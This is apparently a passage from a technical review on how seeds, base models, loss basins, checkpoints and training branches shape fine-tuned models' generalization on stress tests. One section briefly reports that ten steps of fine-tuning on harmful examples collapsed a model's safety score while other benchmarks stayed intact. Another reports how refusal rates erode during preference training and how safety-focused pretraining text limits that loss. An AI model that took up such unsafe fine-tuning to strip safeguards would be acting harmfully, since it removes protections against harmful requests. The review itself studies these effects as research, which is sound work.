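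The base model may affect whether a new fine-tuning seed can change the outcome. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) took tiny transformers pretrained on statements about distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities and fine-tuned them to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The cities in each training question were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the stress test used questions that mixed the two regions.

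For seven of the base models, Yang and Park repeated the fine-tuning with 14 data orders. Base models that had done well or badly the first time generally did so again, and only the ones in between varied much. If large models behave like this, reseeding is most useful when the first few fine-tunes already disagree on the stress test. More seeds may still be worth trying when they agree, because a handful can easily miss an uncommon outcome.

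Recognizing a split also takes many seeds. Most of the recent experiments used only two or three, and any two scores that differ look like two kinds of model. Schreiber and Goldstein's results could come from a single bell curve or from two overlapping groups, and a few dozen more seeds for one of the inconsistent models would probably show which.

### When every fine-tune makes the same mistake

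If fine-tunes of one base model had independent weaknesses, they should disagree most where they are likely to be wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this with reward models, which score text by how much people would like it and supply the reward in reinforcement learning. They started each ensemble member as a copy of one pretrained language model with a new random final layer, then fine-tuned all its weights on a random half of a dataset of human comparisons between two summaries of the same text.

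First they used the disagreement to choose which summaries people should compare next. With 4,096 comparisons, this worked no better than choosing at random. To find out why, they needed exact answers to measure against, so they trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on that model's labels and checked whether the members disagreed most where the ensemble's error was largest.

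The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for three members and rose to 0.36 for 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error, and the members often agreed with each other but were wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. In their view, fine-tuning needs little data because the model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but this also keeps the members alike. They suggest pretraining several models, perhaps smaller ones, or finding methods that work despite the lack of variety.

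They did not pretrain a second model to check, and other explanations are possible. Summaries may be an unusually hard case, and the correlation was still rising with the size of the ensemble, so they think thousands of members might be enough. But later work fits their explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining seeds differ more than those that share a base, and Chang and colleagues found the same for jailbreaks.

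The BERT models have the same weakness on ordinary inputs. All 100 got the same 526 of the 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs wrong, which is about a third of a typical model's errors. As McCoy and colleagues point out, some of those pairs are probably mislabeled, but no way of choosing among the 100 models would have helped on the rest.

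## Whether fine-tuned models fall into separate basins

Geometry may explain why fine-tunes of one base model share so many mistakes. The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Training moves a model downhill. If pretraining ends in a wide valley, every fine-tune may end in that same valley, whatever its seed. The valley is a basin if the loss never rises to a ridge on the straight line between any two models in it. If the models in one basin also generalize in the same way, having a thousand fine-tunes of one base to choose from is no more useful than having one.

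This argument assumes that fine-tunes of one base share a basin, and that models in the same basin behave alike on unfamiliar inputs. Experiments with image models support the first assumption, but some text classifiers fine-tuned from the same base end up in different basins. The second assumption fails even for a model with two weights.

### Barrier height and the convexity gap

To find out what lies between two models with weights θ_A and θ_B, one mixes them weight by weight (interpolation):

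θ_α = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

If a weight is 2.0 in model A and 4.0 in model B, it is 2.5 at α = 0.25. Every α gives a complete network, and L(θ_α) is its loss. The barrier height is the most by which this loss exceeds the same mixture of the two endpoint losses:

BH(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [L(θ_α) − ((1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B))].

The convexity gap, which Juneja and colleagues introduced, is the highest barrier between any two points on the line:

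CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over β and γ of BH(θ_β, θ_γ).

The invented losses below show how the two measures differ.

| | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Barrier height | Convexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Pair 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 |

The models in Pair 3 sit on the outer slopes of two valleys, and the ridge between the valleys has a lower loss than either model. The barrier height is therefore zero, but the convexity gap detects the ridge, because the ridge's loss of 0.38 is 0.08 above the two valley floors. Mixtures with a lower loss than both endpoints also occur in practice. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) reports some and therefore measures barriers from the local minimum.

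Published barriers are not always comparable. Some researchers subtract the plain average of the endpoint losses, so a loss that climbs steadily from 0.20 to 0.60 has a barrier of 0.20 by their formula and zero by the formula above. The spacing of the α values also matters. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), which measured the loss at 21 points per line, warns that it could miss a rise narrower than the gap between points.

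### Image models that share a basin

The idea of a shared basin owes much to *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, by Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019). They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. Then they measured the error along the straight line between the two finished copies' weights, and counted a rise in error of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

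With k = 0, the copies shared only their random starting weights, and the error between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. As k increased, the barrier shrank and then vanished. This happened surprisingly early, after 1.5% and 3% of training for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, and after 16% and 20% for two trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. Copies made later have less time to move apart. To test whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a full-length run for every copy and found the same barriers.

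A fine-tune resembles a copy made at the end of pretraining, except that its training continues on new data. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, took models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. They generally found no barrier between two fine-tunes, and some mixtures of their weights did slightly better than either fine-tune. Models trained from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when they started from the same ones.

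The fine-tunes were also alike in other ways. On clip art, two of them ended 178 units apart in weight space, compared with 822 for two models trained from scratch. There were also fewer test examples that only one of the two models got wrong when both were fine-tunes. This is the best evidence for the geometric argument, but it concerns mistakes on each new task's ordinary test, not a stress test. Comparing two runs is also a poor way to find an uncommon basin. If 12% of fine-tunes ended up in a second basin, two chosen at random would still share a basin 79% of the time.

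### Text classifiers that split into two

Juneja and colleagues compared many more runs and found the split among text classifiers described in the previous section. They used the 100 BERT models trained on MNLI and fine-tuned another 100 on QQP and 48 on CoLA. QQP is a collection of 400,000 pairs of questions, and the task is to tell whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing. CoLA is a collection of example sentences from linguistics papers, and the task is to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones such as "Betsy buttered at the toast".

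They sorted each set without using any stress test:

1. For every pair of models, they measured the loss at steps of a tenth along the line between them, on 512 ordinary held-out examples.
2. They calculated the pair's convexity gap.
3. They treated the gaps as distances and ran a standard clustering method to divide the models into groups.

They compared the groups on stress tests only after that. The tests were the word-overlap pairs from HANS for MNLI, question pairs with rearranged words for QQP, and sentences from other linguistics papers for CoLA. All scores in the table are out of 100, but each task has its own scoring rule, so only scores for the same test are comparable.

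| Task | Ordinary test, larger cluster | Ordinary test, smaller cluster | Stress test, larger cluster | Stress test, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 | 83.9 | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP | 87.9 | 87.2 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA | 60.1 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 57.6 |

The 12 models in the smaller MNLI cluster ignore word order, and all of them scored below about 16 on the stress test. So fine-tunes of a single base model can end up in different basins, and in this case the basin matters for how they generalize. A pool of ten such fine-tunes would have a 72% chance of including at least one from the smaller cluster.

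Most models that end up in the worse basin stay there with more training. Juneja and colleagues followed the QQP models through fine-tuning and found that those near the middle of either cluster moved further into it, but some poor generalizers near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster.

The clusters also differ on the ordinary test. On QQP, the gap between them is 7 standard deviations of the larger cluster on the ordinary test but only 2.4 on the stress test, so a developer could have separated the QQP clusters fairly well with held-out scores alone. Juneja and colleagues concede that rearranged words may not be the right description of how these two clusters differ. They also note that they used the same held-out examples for the clustering and the ordinary scores, which may exaggerate the connection between the two.

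The evidence for a real difference in generalization is stronger on MNLI, where the clusters overlap more on the ordinary test than on the stress test, and the smaller cluster tends to do better on the HANS pairs that test the clause shortcut. A difference in general quality would not produce that pattern. On CoLA the difference appears only in the stress test, but the smaller cluster contains only one of the 48 models.

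The split also depends on the base model and the recipe. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned models had barriers of similar size between them but formed no clear clusters, and they did much better on HANS. BERT's clusters largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the final layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. That makes sense, since every run then starts full fine-tuning from nearly the same place. Training the final layer first might be a good way to avoid bad basins, but it makes a pool of models less varied.

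### Models that rely on different cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) built models with known differences and looked for barriers between them. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 pictures, with its position depending on the correct label. Models trained on these pictures learned to rely on the box, while models trained on the plain pictures ignored it. Every straight line between the two kinds of model crossed a barrier, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to make the models match.

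A curved path could avoid the barrier. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) found curved low-loss paths between independently trained image generators, and between models that match pictures to captions. So basins are separate only in the sense that the loss rises along the straight line between them. Juneja and colleagues also found a curved path between their MNLI clusters. The ordinary loss stayed nearly constant along it, but the loss on the HANS word-overlap pairs rose between the clusters. A great many models with low ordinary loss therefore generalize badly, though training never reaches most of them.

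Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models must rely on different cues if no straight low-loss line joins them, even after reordering their neurons. In supporting experiments, they took a model that had learned to read the box and fine-tuned it on 2,500 pictures without boxes, at several learning rates (the size of the training steps). At a small or medium rate, the model usually stayed connected to the original and kept using the box. At a large rate, a barrier appeared and the model stopped using the box, though large steps also tend to damage the useful features from pretraining.

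This suggested a way to produce a different candidate on purpose. Connectivity-based fine-tuning adds two terms to the loss. One pushes the new model to where a loss barrier separates it from the old one, and the other makes the new model's internal features similar with and without the cue. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning at a small learning rate, for a model pretrained with boxes in 60% of the pictures.

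| Accuracy | Ordinary fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |

The two models perform almost equally well on clean pictures, but only one of them fails when the box is misplaced. Repeating the ordinary fine-tuning with a new seed would probably not have helped much, because the problem came from the base model. But the method needs examples both with and without the cue, so the developer must already know which cue to remove.

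### Barriers between identical models

A barrier by itself doesn't prove that two models differ at all. Take a tiny network with two hidden units that computes the absolute value of x:

f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x).

Model A has weights (1, −1) and model B has weights (−1, 1). They give the same output for every x because B is A with its units swapped. But halfway between them, both weights are zero and the network outputs 0 for every input. On the inputs 1 and −1, the squared error is 0 for both models and 1 at the midpoint. Swapping B's units back removes this error barrier without changing B's outputs.

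The same thing happens in large networks. *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation* (Guerrero Peña, Dubail and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that searches for the reordering of one model's neurons that best matches another model. In *Learned, Then Lost*, two runs that differed only in their seed had very similar features in each layer, with a similarity score of 0.88 to 0.99, but the median similarity was practically zero when the comparison paired units by position.

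Transformers allow other changes that don't affect the output, such as rotating the internal features. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses these to reduce barriers further. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied them to pairs of independently pretrained language models, choosing the changes that minimize the loss along the line between the two models. The table gives the barrier for pairs of Pythia models, in units of loss.

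| Weights per model | Original weights | Neurons and features matched by weight | Changes chosen to lower the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

The barrier also stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights, but it was much higher for a pair of OLMo models with 7 billion, so size alone doesn't determine how high the barrier is. If Li and Shen had only matched by weight, even the 1-billion-weight models would have seemed to lie in completely different basins.

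Models fine-tuned from the same base are easier to compare because they inherit the order of its units. Juneja and colleagues tried to align the neurons within each attention head of their BERT models and found that no reordering was needed. Their clusters are probably real, though the researchers may have missed some other change that would merge them.

### Connected models that behave differently

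Two models can behave differently even when there is no loss barrier between them, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and that in the training data x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the correct output is their common value. Model A has weights (1, 0) and uses only x₁. Model B has weights (0, 1) and uses only x₂. Every weighted average of the two models has zero loss on the training data. But given a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

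Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their conjecture doesn't rule out a straight connection between models that use different cues. They consider such cases mainly theoretical, and expect them when the cues are about equally complex. But some fine-tuned models that use different cues are connected this way in practice.

In the larger MNLI cluster, stress-test scores have a standard deviation of 11 points. With 88 models in that cluster and 12 in the other, the difference between the clusters accounts for only about 29% of the variance in the whole pool, and the rest is within the clusters. A developer who discarded the smaller cluster would lose little useful choice on this test.

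*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested models along the line between two fine-tunes of a released decision-making model. Accuracy dipped by at most 0.7 points, but the two ends gave different answers in 8.3% of cases. The midpoint differed from one end in 4.2% of cases and from the other in 4.7%. These add up to only slightly more than 8.3%, so the answers changed gradually along the line, and nearly all those that changed did so only once.

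*Rewarded soups* (2023) fine-tunes copies of a base model, such as the language model LLaMA, with different rewards, then mixes their weights to trade one goal against another. This is useful only if models in the same connected region can behave differently. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) found that the curvature of the loss surface can also vary along a line where the loss hardly changes.

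### Tests on large language models

Recent work on large language models mostly suggests that ordinary fine-tunes stay close together. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, studied 18 models, the largest with 27 billion weights. When they trained the same behavior twice with different seeds, moving in a straight line between the two sets of weights preserved the behavior, but moving in a random direction did not. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports no measured barriers between fine-tunes of CLIP, a model that links pictures and text, even though each run saw different training examples.

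Gröger and colleagues also offer a reason. They replaced fine-tuning with a single learned vector per layer, added to the model's internal state in the same way for every input. Across 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, practically the same as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains about two hundred times as many numbers. Because the added vectors are constant, only the frozen base model can distinguish one input from another. If ordinary fine-tuning works like this, its candidates will tend to generalize as the base model does.

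That doesn't make them all the same, because different vectors can bring out different abilities. The part of LoRA's effect that varies with the input also kept 61% of the gain on its own, so a constant shift isn't the only way to produce it. The experiment compared only two results trained for the same behavior, so it doesn't show whether they would agree on inputs where the training data don't determine the right behavior.

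A basin also depends on the data used to measure it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, changed the weights of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded benchmark scores. Up to a certain distance, changes in most directions left the scores exactly the same, and this flat region was wider in larger models. But when they fine-tuned one model on harmful examples for just ten steps and moved its original weights in a straight line towards the fine-tuned ones, its safety score collapsed while its mathematics, coding and general knowledge scores stayed intact. Judged only by those three scores, the original and the unsafe version would have seemed to share a basin.

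Whether a basin looks flat also depends on whether it is measured by scores or losses. Chen and colleagues found flat basins only when they scored finished answers as right or wrong. Measures based on the model's probabilities changed smoothly over the same distance, and the wording of answers changed while the answers remained correct. A constant score could therefore hide a small barrier in the loss.

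### Sorting candidates before a stress test

Barriers could still be useful for sorting a pool, since measuring them takes only ordinary data. Juneja and colleagues could predict HANS scores from convexity gaps in the *training* loss. But comparing every pair takes a lot of compute. A pool of 100 models has 4,950 pairs, and testing nine mixtures per pair on 512 examples takes about 23 million evaluations. Running all 100 models on a stress test with 10,000 examples takes only 1 million. Juneja and colleagues' full comparison of 100 models took 114 GPU-hours, nearly a quarter of the 500 they used to fine-tune the QQP models.

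Sorting makes more sense when the stress test takes a lot of work, for example when it needs many long responses and a judge. A developer could compare a small sample of the pool in full, then compare each further candidate with one reference model from each cluster. With two clusters, this takes about 9,200 short evaluations per candidate, while the jailbreak study by Chang and her colleagues used 124,520 responses per model.

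Plain distance between weights may be a good first filter. Clustering BERT models by distance produced clusters about as distinct as those from the convexity gap, and it requires no test data or mixtures. Distance is generally a poor guide to behavior, but it is probably a better one among models fine-tuned from the same base, because their units are still in the same order.

None of this shows which cluster is better. The larger cluster did better on the MNLI stress test, but on CoLA the best model was the single outlier, so a developer who kept only the majority cluster would have discarded it. A developer can more safely use clusters to decide which candidates to test first, taking several from each. When no clusters appear, as with RoBERTa, barriers give no reason to skip any candidate.

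## Checkpoints and late branches of a single run

A developer who has kept thirty checkpoints from one run already has thirty models to test. Early checkpoints differ from the finished model largely because they have learned less, while late ones are about as capable but may be nearly identical to it. Branches take some extra training, but the developer can choose where they start and what data they use.

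### Less trained or differently trained

The disagreement rate can't separate these cases, because a weak model disagrees with a good one whatever it has learned. Fort and colleagues therefore worked out how much disagreement to expect from a loss of accuracy alone. Take a finished model with accuracy a* on a problem with C classes, and change its answers at random until its accuracy falls to a. The damaged copy disagrees with the original on a share of inputs

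d_low = (C − 1)(a* − a) / (Ca* − 1).

If the two models instead make independent errors, they disagree on

d_high = a*(1 − a) + a(1 − a*) + (1 − a*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1).

Suppose there are ten classes, the final model is 90% accurate and an earlier checkpoint is 80% accurate. The lower and upper limits on disagreement are then 11% and 28%. Dividing by the checkpoint's error rate gives scaled disagreements of 0.56 and 1.39, so even a damaged copy of the final model would reach 0.56. For a checkpoint that is also 90% accurate, the lower limit is zero and the upper one is 1.89. Because the limits change with accuracy, a fair comparison has to plot diversity against accuracy.

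Fort and colleagues made such plots in 2019 for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 they used three networks, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. They compared finished models from different random starting weights with models sampled near a single finished one. They had four ways of sampling:

- moving the weights in a random direction
- switching off random units (dropout)
- drawing each weight from a bell curve fitted to its recent values
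- drawing new weights along the main directions in which the weights had recently moved.

The independent models had the better combination of accuracy and disagreement in every case. Sampled models could disagree more with the original only by becoming less accurate. The gap was wider for harder tasks and stronger networks, which suggests that it does not disappear with scale. Checkpoints along a run also gave largely similar predictions, while any two finished runs differed about as much as any other two.

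The researchers then gave the CIFAR-10 models photographs of house numbers, which are unlike anything in their training data. For each source, they measured the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions of five models.

| Source of the five models | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one finished model | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints of one run | 0.153 |
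| Main directions of recent movement | 0.087 |
| Separate bell curve for each weight | 0.034 |

The checkpoints diverged about 40% as much as independent runs did. The images showed house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, so these figures measure how differently the models guess when no guess can be right.

These results are old and come from small image classifiers, but the PolyPythias language models show a similar pattern. Late in training, each run's answers moved closer to its own final answers but not to those of other seeds. Fort and colleagues also found that starting weights contributed more variety than data order did. If that holds elsewhere, checkpoints and branches from one run would both lack the larger source of variety, because they share the same starting weights.

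### Forcing variety into one run

Several researchers have tried to make a single run visit different solutions. The learning rate normally falls during training, and the model settles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, raise the rate again several times, so that the model leaves one solution and settles in another. With M cycles in a run of T steps, the learning rate at step t is

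α(t) = (α₀/2) × [cos(π × mod(t − 1, ⌈T/M⌉) / ⌈T/M⌉) + 1],

where α₀ is the highest rate and mod gives the number of steps since the cycle began. The rate starts each cycle at α₀ and falls almost to zero. The program saves a snapshot there and starts the next cycle from the same weights.

The table shows the test error of a 100-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The total amount of training is the same in every row.

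| What makes the prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| One model, ordinary schedule | 19.25% |
| Average of six checkpoints, ordinary schedule | 19.30% |
| Average of six short runs, each from new starting weights | 18.38% |
| Average of six snapshots, cyclic schedule | 17.41% |

Averaging ordinary checkpoints gained nothing. To see why, the researchers trained a smaller network and mixed the weights of each checkpoint with those of the final model. In this run, the first three checkpoints were much worse than the final model, and the last two were near copies of it, lying in the same minimum. With the cyclic schedule, the snapshots were about as accurate as the final model, and most lay in a different minimum from it.

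For that smaller network, the whole snapshot ensemble took one training run and did about as well as two fully trained independent models, well short of six. The gain also comes from averaging, so someone who deploys a single snapshot doesn't get it. That snapshot was trained on a less favorable schedule, and in about half of the settings the last snapshot was no better than an ordinarily trained model.

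Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, generalize this comparison. Their "deep ensemble equivalent" is the number of independently trained networks whose average predicts as well as the ensemble under test. On CIFAR, it rose almost in proportion to the number of snapshots. On ImageNet it soon levelled off, which they attribute to a poorly tuned schedule. Snapshots save less training than the CIFAR result suggests, because each one needed a whole training cycle and the comparison ignored training time. For one network, about 70 snapshots matched 100 independent models, so the independent models were probably undertrained. The tests used only ordinary images and included no stress test.

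Fort and colleagues measured the diversity of models from a related cyclic method. They ran three cycles from each of three starting points, with 50 passes through the data per cycle. Models from different cycles of one run differed less than models from independent runs did, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Boost Neural Networks by Checkpoints*, leave the learning rate alone and change the importance of the training examples. Their method, CBNN, repeats three steps:

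1. Train for a while, save checkpoint m, and compute its error rate e_m on the training data, counting each example by its current importance.
2. With k classes, compute λ_m = ln[(1 − e_m)/e_m] + ln(k − 1), which is larger for a more accurate checkpoint.
3. Multiply the importance of every correctly classified example by exp(−ηλ_m), then rescale so that the total stays the same.

The next stretch of training then puts slightly more emphasis on the examples the last checkpoint got wrong. With η = 0.01, 100 classes and a 20% error rate, λ is about 6, so correctly classified examples lose about 6% of their importance relative to the others. The method also keeps the sum of the λs below 1/η, so an example that every checkpoint gets wrong can be at most about 2.7 times as important as one that every checkpoint gets right.

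Even so, CBNN worked better than snapshots. On CIFAR-100, one network had an error of 20.87% alone, 19.70% with snapshots and 18.06% with CBNN. For a larger network on ImageNet, snapshots raised the error from 18.30% to 19.16%, while CBNN lowered it to 17.55%. CBNN's checkpoints also had less correlated outputs than the snapshots did.

Wang and colleagues did not measure whether their checkpoints differ as much as separate runs do. They compared CBNN with four independent networks only on training time. CBNN reached 70% accuracy in 4.8 GPU-hours, while the four networks took 17.3. For stress tests, CBNN is also limited by its training data. If a model relies on a misleading cue, CBNN can put more weight on training examples where the cue fails, but a cue that works on every training example produces no errors to correct.

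### Language-model checkpoints as candidates

Heineman and colleagues report that the scores of the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-weight language model spanned 1.7 points on ARC Challenge. If those scores were independent draws from a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.4 points, or five questions. Keeping the best of the 30 would gain less than a point, and much of that would be luck.

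A developer with only one run can still use these fluctuations to guess which benchmarks would vary most across seeds. Across benchmarks, the size of the fluctuations accounted for 82% of the variation in how much scores depended on starting weights, and 86% of the variation in how much they depended on data order. But the checkpoints may not contain the differences a new seed would produce, because a benchmark's score can vary as much across checkpoints as across seeds while different answers change. Researchers often treat the fluctuations as a nuisance. Yamaguchi and colleagues, for instance, average over checkpoints because the differences they study on a grammar test are smaller than the fluctuations within one run.

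Post-training seems to produce more variety. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 mathematics problems and saved eight checkpoints per run. The table shows results for a 7-billion-weight model after reinforcement learning with GRPO.

| Test | Final checkpoint correct | At least one checkpoint correct |
|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 39.7% | 58.7% |
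| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.8% | 89.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 33.8% | 74.7% |

The largest gap, on GPQA, is the least impressive because the questions have four options, and a model that guessed independently at each of eight checkpoints would be right at least once on 90% of them. Lucky guesses are much rarer on the other two tests, which require worked-out answers, although a slight change in the weights can still make a borderline solution right or wrong.

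A second experiment is more convincing because it holds the number of attempts fixed. Li and colleagues generated 64 answers to each competition problem, either all from the final checkpoint or spread over the eight. Spreading them raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by more than 19 points on one test, 13 on another and 4 on a third. The checkpoints evidently have different strengths. But the researchers did not try eight separate training runs, so it is unclear how much of the variety of full reruns the checkpoints provide. The first test also has only 30 problems, so 19 points is about six problems.

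Sampling noise can easily be mistaken for variety here. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorts problems by difficulty according to how often a model solves them in 32 attempts. Repeating the sort with the same checkpoint produced about 81% as much disagreement as comparing models trained with different seeds. With 128 attempts per problem, the figure was still about 74%.

*Paritok-4B* (2026) describes choosing among checkpoints of a 4-billion-weight model that shortens the text a coding agent has to read. The developers compared the last five checkpoints on 100 passages unlike the training data, and their scores for deciding what to cut were within 3 points of each other. The final checkpoint agreed best with the larger model it was imitating, but it compressed the text least. On one workload, it also compressed more at a setting meant to compress less. The developers released the checkpoint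 from step 2,000 of 2,538, the only one to pass all four tests on real traffic. With only four tests, luck may have helped it, but choosing by the usual scores would probably have meant releasing a worse model.

### Branches that differ only by chance

Researchers can branch a run several times and vary one factor, such as data order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this a forked-run experiment. Frankle and colleagues did this with image classifiers, and the copies generally ended in the same loss basin unless they split early in training. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* adds that the curvature of the loss surface can still separate copies that split somewhat later, when the loss itself no longer does.

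In a new data order, every later step is different, so it is hard to tell how much disturbance a run can absorb. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, disturb the weights only once:

1. Train a network up to a chosen time and make two copies.
2. Add a small change to the weights of one copy.
3. Finish training both with the same data order and all other random choices identical.
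4. Measure the barrier between them and the similarity of their internal features.

For a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect 0.5% of the way through. Halfway through, a barrier appeared only when the change was a tenth as large as the random starting weights. Reordering the neurons did not remove the barriers, and internal features differed more after earlier and larger disturbances, so the finished networks probably computed different functions.

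A branch that starts 0.5% of the way through training takes 99.5% as much compute as a full run. A branch from the halfway point takes half as much, but a new seed will usually leave it in the same basin as the original. At least for these classifiers, then, changing only the seed does not produce the equivalent of an independent run for much less compute. A deliberate, larger disturbance might do so. When Kwok and colleagues averaged the disturbed and undisturbed models, accuracy improved more for pairs with less similar features, though this did not hold for a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

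Language models behave less predictably. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERTs checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, disturbing the weights during fine-tuning. On two of five tasks, the fully pretrained checkpoint led to the largest barriers. Fine-tuning OLMo checkpoints on mathematics problems also showed that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable. Kwok and colleagues suspect that long pretraining fits the weights so closely to the pretraining text that they become brittle. A developer with saved checkpoints could try fine-tuning from several, since fine-tunes of the last one don't necessarily vary the least or the most. However, the barriers don't show whether those fine-tunes would behave differently on a stress test.

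Later training usually seems to change a model's internals less than a new pretraining seed does. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measures how much attention models give to each token of a text. A base model and its instruction-tuned version agreed at 0.97 on average, while Pythia models with different pretraining seeds agreed at 0.82. The comparison is rough because the Pythia pairs were scored on longer texts. Even a small internal change can matter a great deal, especially if it comes from training on new data.

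### Branches trained on different data

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, started from a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open language model, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained six branches from it for 500 million tokens each, about 1% of the tokens already used. Each branch used a different type of text: ordinary web text, differently filtered web text, writing about norms and values, safety text, mathematical web text, or synthetic educational text. The safety text described harmful requests, with unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies.

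Every branch then went through the same post-training. Supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples taught each branch to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The preferences concerned general helpfulness, so any drop in refusals at this stage was a side effect.

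After supervised fine-tuning, the web-text and safety-text branches were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The safety-text branch refused slightly less, 88.2% against 89.5%. The table shows how many points of refusal each branch lost during DPO, and includes a model that skipped the extra 500 million tokens.

| Test of harmful requests | No branch | Web text | Safety text |
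|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Training on more text of any kind may have helped a little, but the safety text reduced the loss by another 8.2 points. New seeds for the later stages made little difference by comparison, with standard deviations in the average loss of 0.8 points for web text and 0.1 for safety text. Applying the variance-share formula to the F statistics that Lu and colleagues report shows the same change across all six branches. The choice of branch accounted for about 43% of the variance in refusal after supervised fine-tuning, when the total spread was small, and about 84% after DPO.

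The three seeds covered only the stages after the branch. There was no second web-text branch with a new data order, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the effect of changing the seed within the branch. The other branches give some indirect evidence. Filtered web text and mathematical text gave no protection, and writing about norms gave almost none, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. Only the educational text had a clear partial effect. The gap between web and safety text also appeared in a Pythia model, where the web branch lost 25.3 points and the safety branch 10.5. It appeared again when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on arithmetic. Both branches learned to find greatest common divisors equally well, but the web branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety branch 6.1.

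The safety text had to come last to make much difference. In a separate experiment, two branches trained on the same filtered web text and the same safety text, in opposite orders. The branch that ended with the safety text lost 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on the three tests, while the branch that began with it lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7, about as much as branches with no safety text.

Starting the branch later weakened the effect. With the same 500 million tokens in the branch, the advantage of safety text over web text fell from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens of pretraining to 3.0 at 504 billion (with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds) and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The first figure is above 8.2 because these results include some test prompts that overlap with the safety text. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the branch's shrinking share of all the training. As evidence, they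 report that shortening the branch at the 49-billion-token checkpoint left a clear effect with 50 million tokens but almost none with 5 million.

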